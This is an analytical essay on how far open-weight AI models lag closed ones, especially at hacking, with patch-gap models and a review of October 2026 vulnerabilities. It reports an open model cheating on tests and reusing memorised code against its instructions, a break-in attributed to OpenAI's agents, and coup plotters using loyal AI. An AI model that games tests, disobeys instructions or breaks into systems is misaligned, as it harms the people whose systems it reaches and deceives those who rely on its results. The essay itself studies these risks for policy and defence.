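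How well wide access protects against a coup depends on how far the public's AI lags behind the plotters'. A lag of three months might be tolerable while progress is steady, but Davidson and colleagues warn that a few months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI speeds up its own development. Protection also depends on who has more computing power. Barak counts on this to favour law-abiding people over criminals, but a company or government with the largest data centres could also outthink citizens who run the same model on their laptops.

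Competition also has less time to stop a coup than to bring down high fees. If a platform charges too much, a rival or a regulator can still correct that years later. Davidson and colleagues fear that coup leaders with loyal AI could replace even their closest human allies and stay in power indefinitely. That would be lock-in, a situation that the people living under it can no longer change. Rivals would have to be strong enough to stop the coup when it happened, because they might never get another chance.

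## How far openly available AI lags behind the best closed models

Most measurements from 2026 put the diffusion lag, the time it takes for AI that only a few companies have to reach everyone, at between two and seven months. A city replacing its waterworks controls and a parliament that fears a coup both need to know how long this lag is. It is so short mainly because some developers give their models away. Falling costs alone would take years to spread a capability that far.

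### How a capability gets out

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else gets the finished model without paying for its training.

A rival can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model a great many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. Ordinary paid access can be enough for this, so a company that sells its model to the public can also make it possible for rivals to imitate it.

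Outsiders find distillation hard to prove. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that matched leading American models on some security tests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested it may be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. If it is true, American companies could lengthen the lag by selling their strongest models only to vetted customers.

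Someone who stole a closed frontier model would have the same model as its developer. Tests of open models can't detect this, because a thief who wants an advantage has no reason to publish the model. The measured lag therefore covers only what the public can get, and a well-funded spy agency might have something better.

Falling costs spread capabilities even if nobody publishes, imitates or steals anything. Better algorithms and cheaper chips let developers match last year's results for less money, until a small company can afford what once only a very large one could.

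### The wait without open models

Suppose a training run costs C today and the cost of reaching the same result falls k-fold every year. After t years it costs C/kᵗ. It comes within a budget B when C/kᵗ = B, which gives

t = log(C/B) / log k.

If a training run costs $100 million and a group has $1 million to spend, C/B is 100. If costs fall threefold a year, the group can afford the run after log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. If they fall sixfold a year, it waits about 2.6 years. Both rates are illustrative, though Mosaic's claimed tenfold saving over two years equals about 3.2-fold a year.

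A group with $10 million instead of $1 million would get there only 2.1 years sooner at the slower rate and 1.3 years sooner at the faster one. A private person with $10,000 would wait 8.4 years at the slower rate or 5.1 years at the faster one. The real waits would probably be longer, because the formula leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and assumes that the ideas that cut costs become public.

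Publishing the weights removes this wait, because somebody else has already paid C. If an open model matches the frontier after four months, the group with $1 million gets the capability about 13 times sooner than it would at the slower rate and about 8 times sooner than at the faster one. It then pays only to run the model.

Cheaper training doesn't by itself let small developers catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown, who have studied how computing efficiency affects the spread of AI, point out that the leaders benefit from the same gains. In their example, a leader that keeps spending $100 million a year gets three times as much for its money after one year and 100 times as much after 4.2 years. By the time a small developer can train today's frontier model, the leader is as far ahead in effective computing as it was at the start, or further if it has also raised its spending.

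This lag gives some help to defenders who have the leading model, because they encounter each new danger before most attackers do. It helps less if the danger begins once a model reaches a fixed level of skill, such as an expert virologist's, because a better model in another country may not stop an attacker whose own model has reached that level.

### Four months behind, on average

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking the best open model's score and finding when a closed model first scored as high. Using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. In 2024, Epoch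 AI's estimate was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary*. On these figures, open models did most of their catching up before 2026.

A change of one month is weak evidence of a trend, because the scores are uncertain. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6 and a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out three days later with a score of 158.2 and a range of 155.4 to 165.8. The ranges overlap by almost four points.

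The lag also grows between releases. On Raschka's figures, it rose from 64 days on 4 November to 93 on 3 December. That increase equals the 29 days that had passed, which suggests that no open model set a new record in between. If a record-setting open model appeared every four months, each two months behind at release, the lag would grow from two months to six before each new release and average four.

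### The lag in hacking skill

A model's general score is a poor guide to how much harm it could help with, so the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a seasoned expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

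AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released.

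AISI estimates from both kinds of test that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It trusts the short tasks more because it has fewer simulated networks. Those networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But it warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

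The open models were cheaper to run. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 later got further than GLM-5.2 on the same network. In a joint test with AISI, CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

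Experts disagree about how far Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lagged behind the best closed models when it came out in August 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag at six to seven months, using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, estimated about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry and NIST used different tests and may also have counted back from different dates.

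### Three tests in the autumn of 2026

Private companies tested newer models that autumn, and their results range from a large closed lead to a small open one.

Vals, which specialises in evaluating AI, built two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report, the models had to break into one company from its public website and, in the harder scenario, get through one company's network to reach another's. The closed model tested was GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme.

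Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios from its own test suite. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company builds such scenarios from real incidents, with several possible paths, so that a model has to plan and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and that Irregular had never seen an open-weight model do better.

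Infosecurity Magazine reports that A Security, an Israeli company, compared two Chinese open-weight models with five closed ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The company built test labs of web applications, planted 14 flaws in each lab, and gave every model the same 100 leads to follow up in three separate runs.

| Tester | What it counted | Open model | Closed model | Cost, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
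| Vals | Objectives reached in two networks | DeepSeek, 73% | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, 81% | $2–3 and $17–46 per attempt |
| Irregular | Scenarios completed | GLM-5.3, 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test | Not given |
| A Security | Planted flaws found per run | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 86% | $0.81 and $9.54 per confirmed flaw |

Open models weren't always cheaper. In A Security's test, GLM-5.3 found 86% of the flaws per run at $10.49 each, slightly more than Gemini 3.8 Flash cost. A Security's prices cover only the agents that exploited the flaws, so a full scan would cost more.

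### Why the results disagree

The choice of closed model explains part of the disagreement. A Security tested none of Anthropic's models, while Irregular's comparison uses OpenAI's flagship. Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, compared the open model GLM-5.3 with Claude models. Its *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* gives GLM-5.3 a combined score of 23.8% for finding one common kind of flaw, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.8's 23.6%. But the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6%. GLM-5.3 was usually right when it reported a flaw, but it found only 14% of the real ones, compared with 59% for Opus 5.

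The strongest model in a test may not be the strongest in existence. Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, warns in Mediafax that American laboratories may have better systems they haven't released. Any lag measured from public releases leaves out the time a company kept its model to itself before release.

Small differences in skill matter more in longer attacks. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 99% of the time and another 96% of the time, and a single failure ends the attack. Over 32 steps, the better model would succeed 72% of the time (0.99³²) and the weaker one 27% (0.96³²). The test results fit this pattern quite well. Open models did best in A Security's test, which gave models specific leads and ran them inside a ready-made system of four agents, so they had less planning to do. In Vals' harder scenario, DeepSeek reached 21 of 31 objectives and the American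 model reached 27, a wider gap than in the test as a whole.

Low prices can make up for some of this. If failures were independent, four attempts by the weaker model would have about the same 72% chance of success as one attempt by the better model. At Vals' prices, four attempts with DeepSeek would cost $8 to $12, still less than one with GPT-6 Sol. But retrying doesn't help much if a model keeps getting stuck at the same point, and on a real network each failure could alert somebody.

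Models can also do well on a test because the answers were in their training data. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 reproduced memorised code even though its instructions forbade it. Closed models rely on memory too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily make the gap look smaller than it is. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on software engineering problems that CAISI had written itself, although Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. A Security also wrote new problems, so memorised answers can't explain its result.

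Chance may better explain DeepSeek's lead over Gemini, which is one flaw per run. In a lab with 14 flaws, 93% is 13 and 86% is 12.

By late 2026, open models had probably matched many good closed models on short, well-defined tasks. They still trailed the best ones on long attacks. Irregular saw progress in GLM-5.3 that it had first seen in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months on such attacks.

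### Whether developers will keep publishing

These lags depend on capable developers continuing to release their models openly, and two of the leading Chinese developers became more cautious in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while letting selected security partners use the model. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. By Z.ai's own figures, the model was better at this than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, but worse than both at developing exploits.

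Z.ai then published the weights. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic got round the safeguards with relatively simple techniques, which suggests that the extra work on them achieved little. Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own restricted Mythos model.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed data about hacking from the training material and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept general programming. According to The Indian Express, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5%, so the precautions doubled the failure rate. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures when Moonshot announced them. Moonshot then published the weights as planned.

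Filtering the training data may hold up longer as a safeguard than training a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model, though a well-equipped group could still do that. Moonshot also says only that it wants to avoid releasing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which leaves it free to release a model that can do anything a closed model already can. If other developers adopted the same rule, open models would remain behind closed ones in hacking, but the gap could be small.

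The Chinese government may set a stricter limit. Draft export controls from the autumn of 2026 would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. If officials count a general model that is good at finding vulnerabilities as such a tool, Z.ai and Moonshot might have to keep their best models in China. Mistral and Amazon could still publish theirs, so open models would probably fall further behind the best closed ones but not disappear.

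Money may be a stronger reason to stop releasing open models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and notes that it is hard to make money from free models. Alibaba already keeps some of its better models closed. According to Epoch AI's records, it published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025 but offered the stronger Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service in March 2026.

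The public needs only one developer to keep publishing, though. If five companies can each build a model near the frontier, and each independently has a 50% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. But a government rule or a fall in investment could discourage all five together, which would make the chance much lower.

### Who has to wait

A company that withholds a model hopes to delay criminals, but it also delays people who would use the model for protection. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically, using three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as spy agencies, can steal a model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries. Opportunists will misuse only what they can easily get. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteer software maintainers, who often have no other way to get an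 equivalent model.

The model treats the wait for an equivalent as random, with a constant chance of success over time, so a group that succeeds at rate λ per year waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's starting values, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With these values, withholding gives the attackers an average head start of about four and a half months. In general, withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when the attackers' rate is higher.

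Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents because safeguards kept American frontier models from helping, Axios reports.

That doesn't settle the case for publishing, because without publication opportunists would have almost nothing. The chance that a group still has no equivalent model after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the model's usefulness that publication adds for that group at that point. After one year, this share is 39% for sophisticated attackers, 50% for defenders, and close to 100% for opportunists.

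If all three groups used the model equally effectively, publishing it would do far more harm (0.39 + 1) than good (0.50). If opportunists did only a tenth as much harm with it, the total harm would be 0.49, nearly equal to the good. Commey then adds a term for harm that persists because nobody can recall the weights. Withholding the model therefore helps when the total harm it prevents, from determined attackers, opportunists and irreversible release, is greater than the protection it denies defenders. Each policy, from keeping a model closed to publishing it with minimal restrictions, came out best under some of the assumptions Commey tried.

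A company can also give defenders the model early and publish it later, as Z.ai did. They gain an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers find an equivalent and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the weights come out after τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. Suppose defenders need three months on average, so that μ is 4, and λ is 0.95 as before. With a two-week window, the chance is about 14%. With six months, it is about 74%. On these assumptions Z.ai's delay was long enough to protect only the quickest organisations, though some defenders had already been using closed models of similar skill for months.

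The model assumes that each group finds an equivalent independently, but in 2026 capabilities ordinarily spread when a rival publishes comparable weights, which attackers and defenders all get on the same day. An American company that keeps its weights closed therefore delays people who have no other way to get the capability by about as long as open models lag closed ones, roughly four months on Epoch AI's general index. It can't extend that delay unless its competitors hold back too.

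## Whether software defenders can keep up with AI-assisted attackers

Cybersecurity is the first real test of wide access to advanced AI, because attackers and defenders already use similar models on the same software. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. Anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since late August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it gives the public abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but outside tests and the events of October 2026 provide some independent evidence.

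### How long systems stay exposed

Attackers do much of their harm in the patch gap, before owners have installed a fix that already exists. Suppose that owners fix half of the remaining unpatched systems every h days, and that attackers have a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) t days after the patch comes out. The share of systems still exposed at that point is

2^(−t/h).

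If the number of unpatched systems halves every 30 days, half are still exposed to an exploit that takes 30 days to build, and 98% to one that takes a day. Attackers used to need weeks to build an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, when 26% of systems would still be exposed at that rate of patching. In September 2026, attackers began using a flaw in GitLab, a system for storing and managing code, one day after the flaw was disclosed (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026).

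The share depends only on the ratio of t to h. If attackers cut t from 30 days to one, defenders have to cut h from 30 days to one to keep the share at 50%, which looks hopeless for most organisations.

The outlook is better if attackers need time to work through their targets, because the damage then depends on how long each system stays exposed. If half the remaining vulnerable systems are patched every h days, and attacks begin t days after the patch is released, the average exposure is (h/ln 2) × 2^(−t/h) days. With h at 30, cutting t from 30 to one raises the average from about 22 days to 42, and it can't exceed about 43 however fast attackers become. If defenders then cut h to 15, it falls back to about 21. By this measure, patching twice as fast cancels a thirtyfold gain in the attackers' speed. But if an automated attack can reach the whole internet in an afternoon, the damage depends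 instead on the share of systems still unpatched when it starts.

### Working exploits within hours

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how far AI can shorten t. They studied N-days, which are publicly known flaws that some systems haven't yet patched, and switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's models.

In the first experiment, each model received the published code changes for 18 security fixes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. It also received the engine from before and after each fix, but had no internet access. Mythos Preview crashed the old version but not the fixed one for 14 of the 18 flaws. It turned eight of those crashes into working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla's users would have waited 18 days for the release containing the first fix. Claude Opus 4.8, a model on general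 sale, built two working exploits.

Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program. Given 21 flaws, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The eight cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model produced any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those. It would have finished all eight exploits before Windows Autopatch, a fairly quick update service, delivered the patch to any machine.

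These were laboratory results. The Firefox test used the engine alone, without the rest of the browser's protections, and the Windows flaws help only an attacker who can already run a program on the machine. A real attacker also has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. This overstates their own results, because the model failed to turn most of the patches into exploits and the Windows exploits alone cost over $15,000.

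An open model has since done something similar against the complete browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to imitate an unsophisticated hacker who uses GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes some fixes before it ships them, and the model used those fixes to build a web page that copied a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and no provider's safeguards intervened. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, and the fastest took 12.

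In the formula, t was zero or less, because attackers could have had the exploit ready on the day of the release. Every user was exposed, so installing updates promptly would not have helped. Only Mozilla could close this gap, by keeping fixes private until it was ready to ship them or by shipping sooner, though it already releases updates weekly.

The $1,000 excludes more than $100,000 that Epoch AI spent on preparation and earlier experiments. A criminal would have to spend something similar or get the finished set-up from someone else. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, so a well-defended program could still resist the best open hacking model of the time. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models favour attackers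 or defenders overall.

### When both sides search harder

Defenders would have less need to hurry if they found the flaws first and fixed them quietly. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. In their model a program has N flaws, attackers put in enough effort to find A of them and defenders enough to find D. The expected number of flaws that attackers know and defenders don't is

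min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N.

If attackers and defenders each find x of a program's N flaws, attackers can expect to have x(1 − x/N) that defenders have missed. With 100 flaws, that is nine if each side finds ten, 25 if each finds 50, nine again if each finds 90, and none if each finds all 100. Extra effort on both sides helps attackers at first, because two people searching a large program rarely find the same flaw, but it later helps defenders, because few flaws remain for them to miss.

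Defenders who search harder than attackers do better throughout. If they find twice as many flaws as attackers do, attackers never know of more than 12.5 flaws that defenders have missed. Barak's point that law-abiding people have more computing power would therefore matter a great deal, provided they use it to search for flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently, that effort yields results at a constant rate and that nobody adds new flaws. Assuming independence probably makes their model too pessimistic here, because attackers and defenders who run similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. But the model is too optimistic in leaving out new flaws, since companies keep writing code, much of it now with AI. Defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

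The theory therefore predicts different outcomes for different programs in the years just after 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fit 14 months' worth of fixes into 30 days. A browser with that much help may already be past the attackers' peak, while a neglected program with two volunteers may still be far from it.

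The model also leaves out the patch gap, so it wrongly treats a flaw as harmless once defenders know about it. If defenders find and fix all 100 flaws but 30% of systems never receive the patches, attackers have no secret flaws left, but they can still use 100 published ones against each of those systems. A burst of discovery by defenders can therefore increase the risk to organisations that are slow to patch before it makes anyone safer.

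### October 2026

Five security problems became public between 16 and 23 October, and people in the field began to speak of "Black October". The table shows their status around the end of the month, mostly as recorded by the security company Hacktron. CISA is the American cybersecurity agency.

| Problem | Fix available | Attempted attacks | Confirmed break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plex | Early August | From 17 October | Yes, but nobody has published a count |
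| eMudhra keys | Browser blocks from 17 October | None known | None |
| PHP, two flaws | 21 October | From 17 October, then millions | 24 firewalls and an internal server |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | 12 October | Several, including one on Alpine Linux | No named victim, though CISA cites ongoing attacks |
| GitLab, newer flaw | 21 October | None reported | None |
| Brotli | 21 October | At least one, which failed when researchers replayed it | CISA lists it as exploited, with few public details |

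The first case involved Plex, whose software people use to stream films from a computer at home. The company fixed four linked flaws in an August update, but many owners never installed it. More than two months after the fix, on 16 October, someone published a description of the flaws. A day later, attackers broke into a honeypot, a decoy server that a researcher had set up to attract them, and installed software that mines cryptocurrency or relays other people's internet traffic. Hacktron doesn't say who discovered the Plex, GitLab or Brotli flaws and doesn't mention AI in connection with finding them, so these cases provide little evidence about AI-assisted discovery.

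On 17 October a researcher known as Wayne reported eight faulty keys at eMudhra, an Indian company whose digital certificates tell browsers that a website is genuine. Anyone with the keys could have impersonated any website. According to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026), each key should have been a random number more than 100 digits long, but one was the number 4. A faulty script had made a second, weak set of keys in April 2025, and staff picked the weak set because the labels looked alike.

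The Indian Express' *‘Potentially catastrophic’* (2026) mentions AI-assisted techniques in connection with Wayne's discovery, but AI can't have been essential, since another researcher recovered the keys on a laptop in under a second. Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Nobody has confirmed any misuse, but the keys had been guessable for almost 18 months. According to Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes*, a forged certificate used against devices that don't check the public logs would leave no public record.

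PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites, is the case in which AI clearly mattered. Its developers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but saw no way to exploit it and couldn't settle on a fix. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Calif, a security firm, began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July, at the PHP Foundation's request. Calif found an exploitable flaw on 11 August, OpenAI's researchers found the same flaw later that day, and Google's security company Wiz independently found another. This is weak evidence that people with similar tools find similar flaws, which is the condition that favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

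Human experts still did part of the work. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that the developers had left the bug alone because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Tom's Hardware concludes from this that the flaws might have stayed harmless without AI. That would be a good argument against looking for them only if attackers were never going to have such models.

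AI helped find the flaws in two weeks, but developers then needed about ten weeks to fix them. They planned to publish the fix on 22 October, but a self-employed consultant posted news of the flaws on an internet forum two days early. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, his contact had told him there was no embargo, and others leaked the news too. Preparing a fix for such common software means telling many people about the flaws. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking the news, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

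The PHP Foundation released the fix on 21 October. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had seen thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP* (Richter, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive as counting tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by that night. Amazon traced one attempt back to 17 October, so somebody had learned of the flaws before the public leak. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* reports that the tools used in these early attacks did not seem to work. On 24 October, however, attackers ran commands on three decoy servers that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had deliberately made easy to attack.

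The newer GitLab flaw had the highest possible severity score, but nobody has reported an attack that used it. Attackers did target the flaw that GitLab had fixed on 12 October. One of the projects they went after was Alpine Linux, a volunteer project whose operating system runs inside a lot of other software. Alpine had tried to update but installed the wrong version. It found no sign of a break-in but couldn't rule one out, so it rebuilt the server and reset every password.

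Brotli is a Google tool that many programs use to compress data. ELLIO, a company that monitors attacks, recorded one attempt to exploit a flaw in Brotli. It replayed the attack 50 times in a laboratory, and the last stage failed every time. Microsoft and Amazon, whose products include their own copies of Brotli, were still releasing fixes in the last week of October.

### Break-ins and other damage

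The best-documented PHP intrusions show human attackers using AI tools against real systems. The security firm Dream recovered the logs of a campaign it believes is linked to China, though it hasn't identified the attackers. They scanned 19,000 firewalls in four countries and found 240 vulnerable ones. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that they got into 24, and that only about 10% of their attempts worked. They used one of those firewalls to reach the internal network of an organisation affiliated with the US government, where they stole login credentials.

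Dream found Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on the attackers' machines, along with hacking software set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* says that AI's exact role remains unclear, and Hacktron adds that Dream has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The campaign therefore doesn't show that AI gave anyone a new ability, and a capable spy agency could have carried it out without AI.

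An exploit for one PHP system rarely works on the next, so an attacker has to adapt it each time. In Hacktron's tests, frontier models did this within hours, but none of the open models tested succeeded. If open models lag frontier models in hacking skill by four to seven months, defenders had that long to patch PHP before the work became easy for anyone with a downloaded model.

Attackers did far more visible damage in the spring through a flaw in cPanel, a program web-hosting companies use to manage servers. Help Net Security's *Multiple threat actors actively exploit cPanel vulnerability (CVE-2026-41940)* (2026) reports that an internet search in early May found 7,135 cPanel servers with files encrypted by ransomware. Some attackers also wiped the backups. That is about 300 times the number of firewalls in Dream's report, though the two counts used different methods and both miss hidden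 victims. Help Net Security doesn't attribute the cPanel attacks to AI. The comparison suggests that how easy a flaw is to exploit matters more than how well known or widespread it is, and that AI would therefore do the most harm by making difficult flaws, like those in PHP, as easy to exploit as cPanel's.

Most of October's visible disruption came from precautions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mainly while staff installed updates, and The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports similar interruptions in Finland and Japan. Some European hospitals shut down their websites, according to Richter, and so did the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whose economic database people use worldwide. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reported that attackers had used the PHP flaws to breach a European government, but later withdrew the claim.

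None of these accounts gives a total for the money lost in October. For a longer period, Hive Security (2026) cites Verizon's annual report, in which exploited flaws were the most common way into victims' systems, at 31% of breaches. Rapid growth in that share would be worrying, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the attackers used AI.

### Who gets patched last

PHP patching began quickly and then stalled. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that owners upgraded about 4.3 million services on each of two days, and that the pace then fell sharply. Wiz figures reported by Hacktron show the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet falling by about 67% in the first week, which gives an h of 4.4 days in the patch-gap formula. But the search company Censys found that owners had updated only 11.2 million of the 43.7 million PHP services whose version it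 could see, which gives an h of about 16 days. The Censys count probably overstates the danger, because it relies on the version a server reports, and some Linux suppliers fix a flaw without changing that number.

Patching slows over time, so a constant half-life h can't describe it. Organisations with good staff and automatic updates patch in the first days, which leaves the owners least able to patch. If a share u of systems never gets patched and the rest are patched with half-life h, the share exposed after t days is u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/h). With u at 30% and h at 4.4 days, about 53% of systems are still exposed after a week and 31% after a month. Better tools for the quick organisations would barely change the one-month figure.

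Much of this remainder is old software. The PHP Foundation doesn't fix versions it no longer supports. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) puts these at 73% of installations, while The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) cites a smaller survey that found 59%. Volunteers and hosting companies can fill some of the gap. According to Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý was among those who provided updates for older versions. Most of the web depends on PHP, but the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. It has described its slow response as a structural failure.

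Many other owners don't know they have anything to patch. A firewall's control page may run on PHP, and Brotli may be built into a program that doesn't list it. On 28 October the Dutch national cybersecurity centre was tracking 757 products for the PHP flaws. Their makers had fixed 144, another 218 were vulnerable, and investigators were still checking 354. If an organisation patches nine of its ten machines, attackers can still get in through the tenth. A week after the disclosure, nearly half of the organisations in Wiz's data still had at least one vulnerable machine.

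Xiao and colleagues expect medical devices and household gadgets to be harmed along with industrial controls, because all three are hard to update. eMudhra's keys face the same problem in routers and payment terminals. Central services can protect some of these slow-to-update systems. Cloudflare began blocking known PHP attacks about nine hours before the announcement, even for non-paying customers. Such protection is very valuable to a small charity, but it also makes the charity more dependent on one company, as Schneier warned.

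### Open models on the defenders' side

Small defenders can also use models that require no approval, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. A company under attack has no time to argue with a supplier about safeguards, and it may prefer to keep its logs on its own machines.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, claims that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. One successful defence does show that defenders need capable AI, but publishing model weights may not be the only way to provide it. A closed developer could admit hospitals and software maintainers to a trusted access programme before an emergency.

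Other companies publish models built for defence, such as Cisco's Antares models, which search code for vulnerabilities and which anyone can download. They help maintainers find bugs in programs they can change, but do much less for the owner of an old payment terminal who already knows about a flaw and is waiting for the manufacturer to fix it. Open models therefore help most with finding flaws, while the longest delays in October came in repairing them and installing the fixes.

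### Whether an open Mythos would have been survivable

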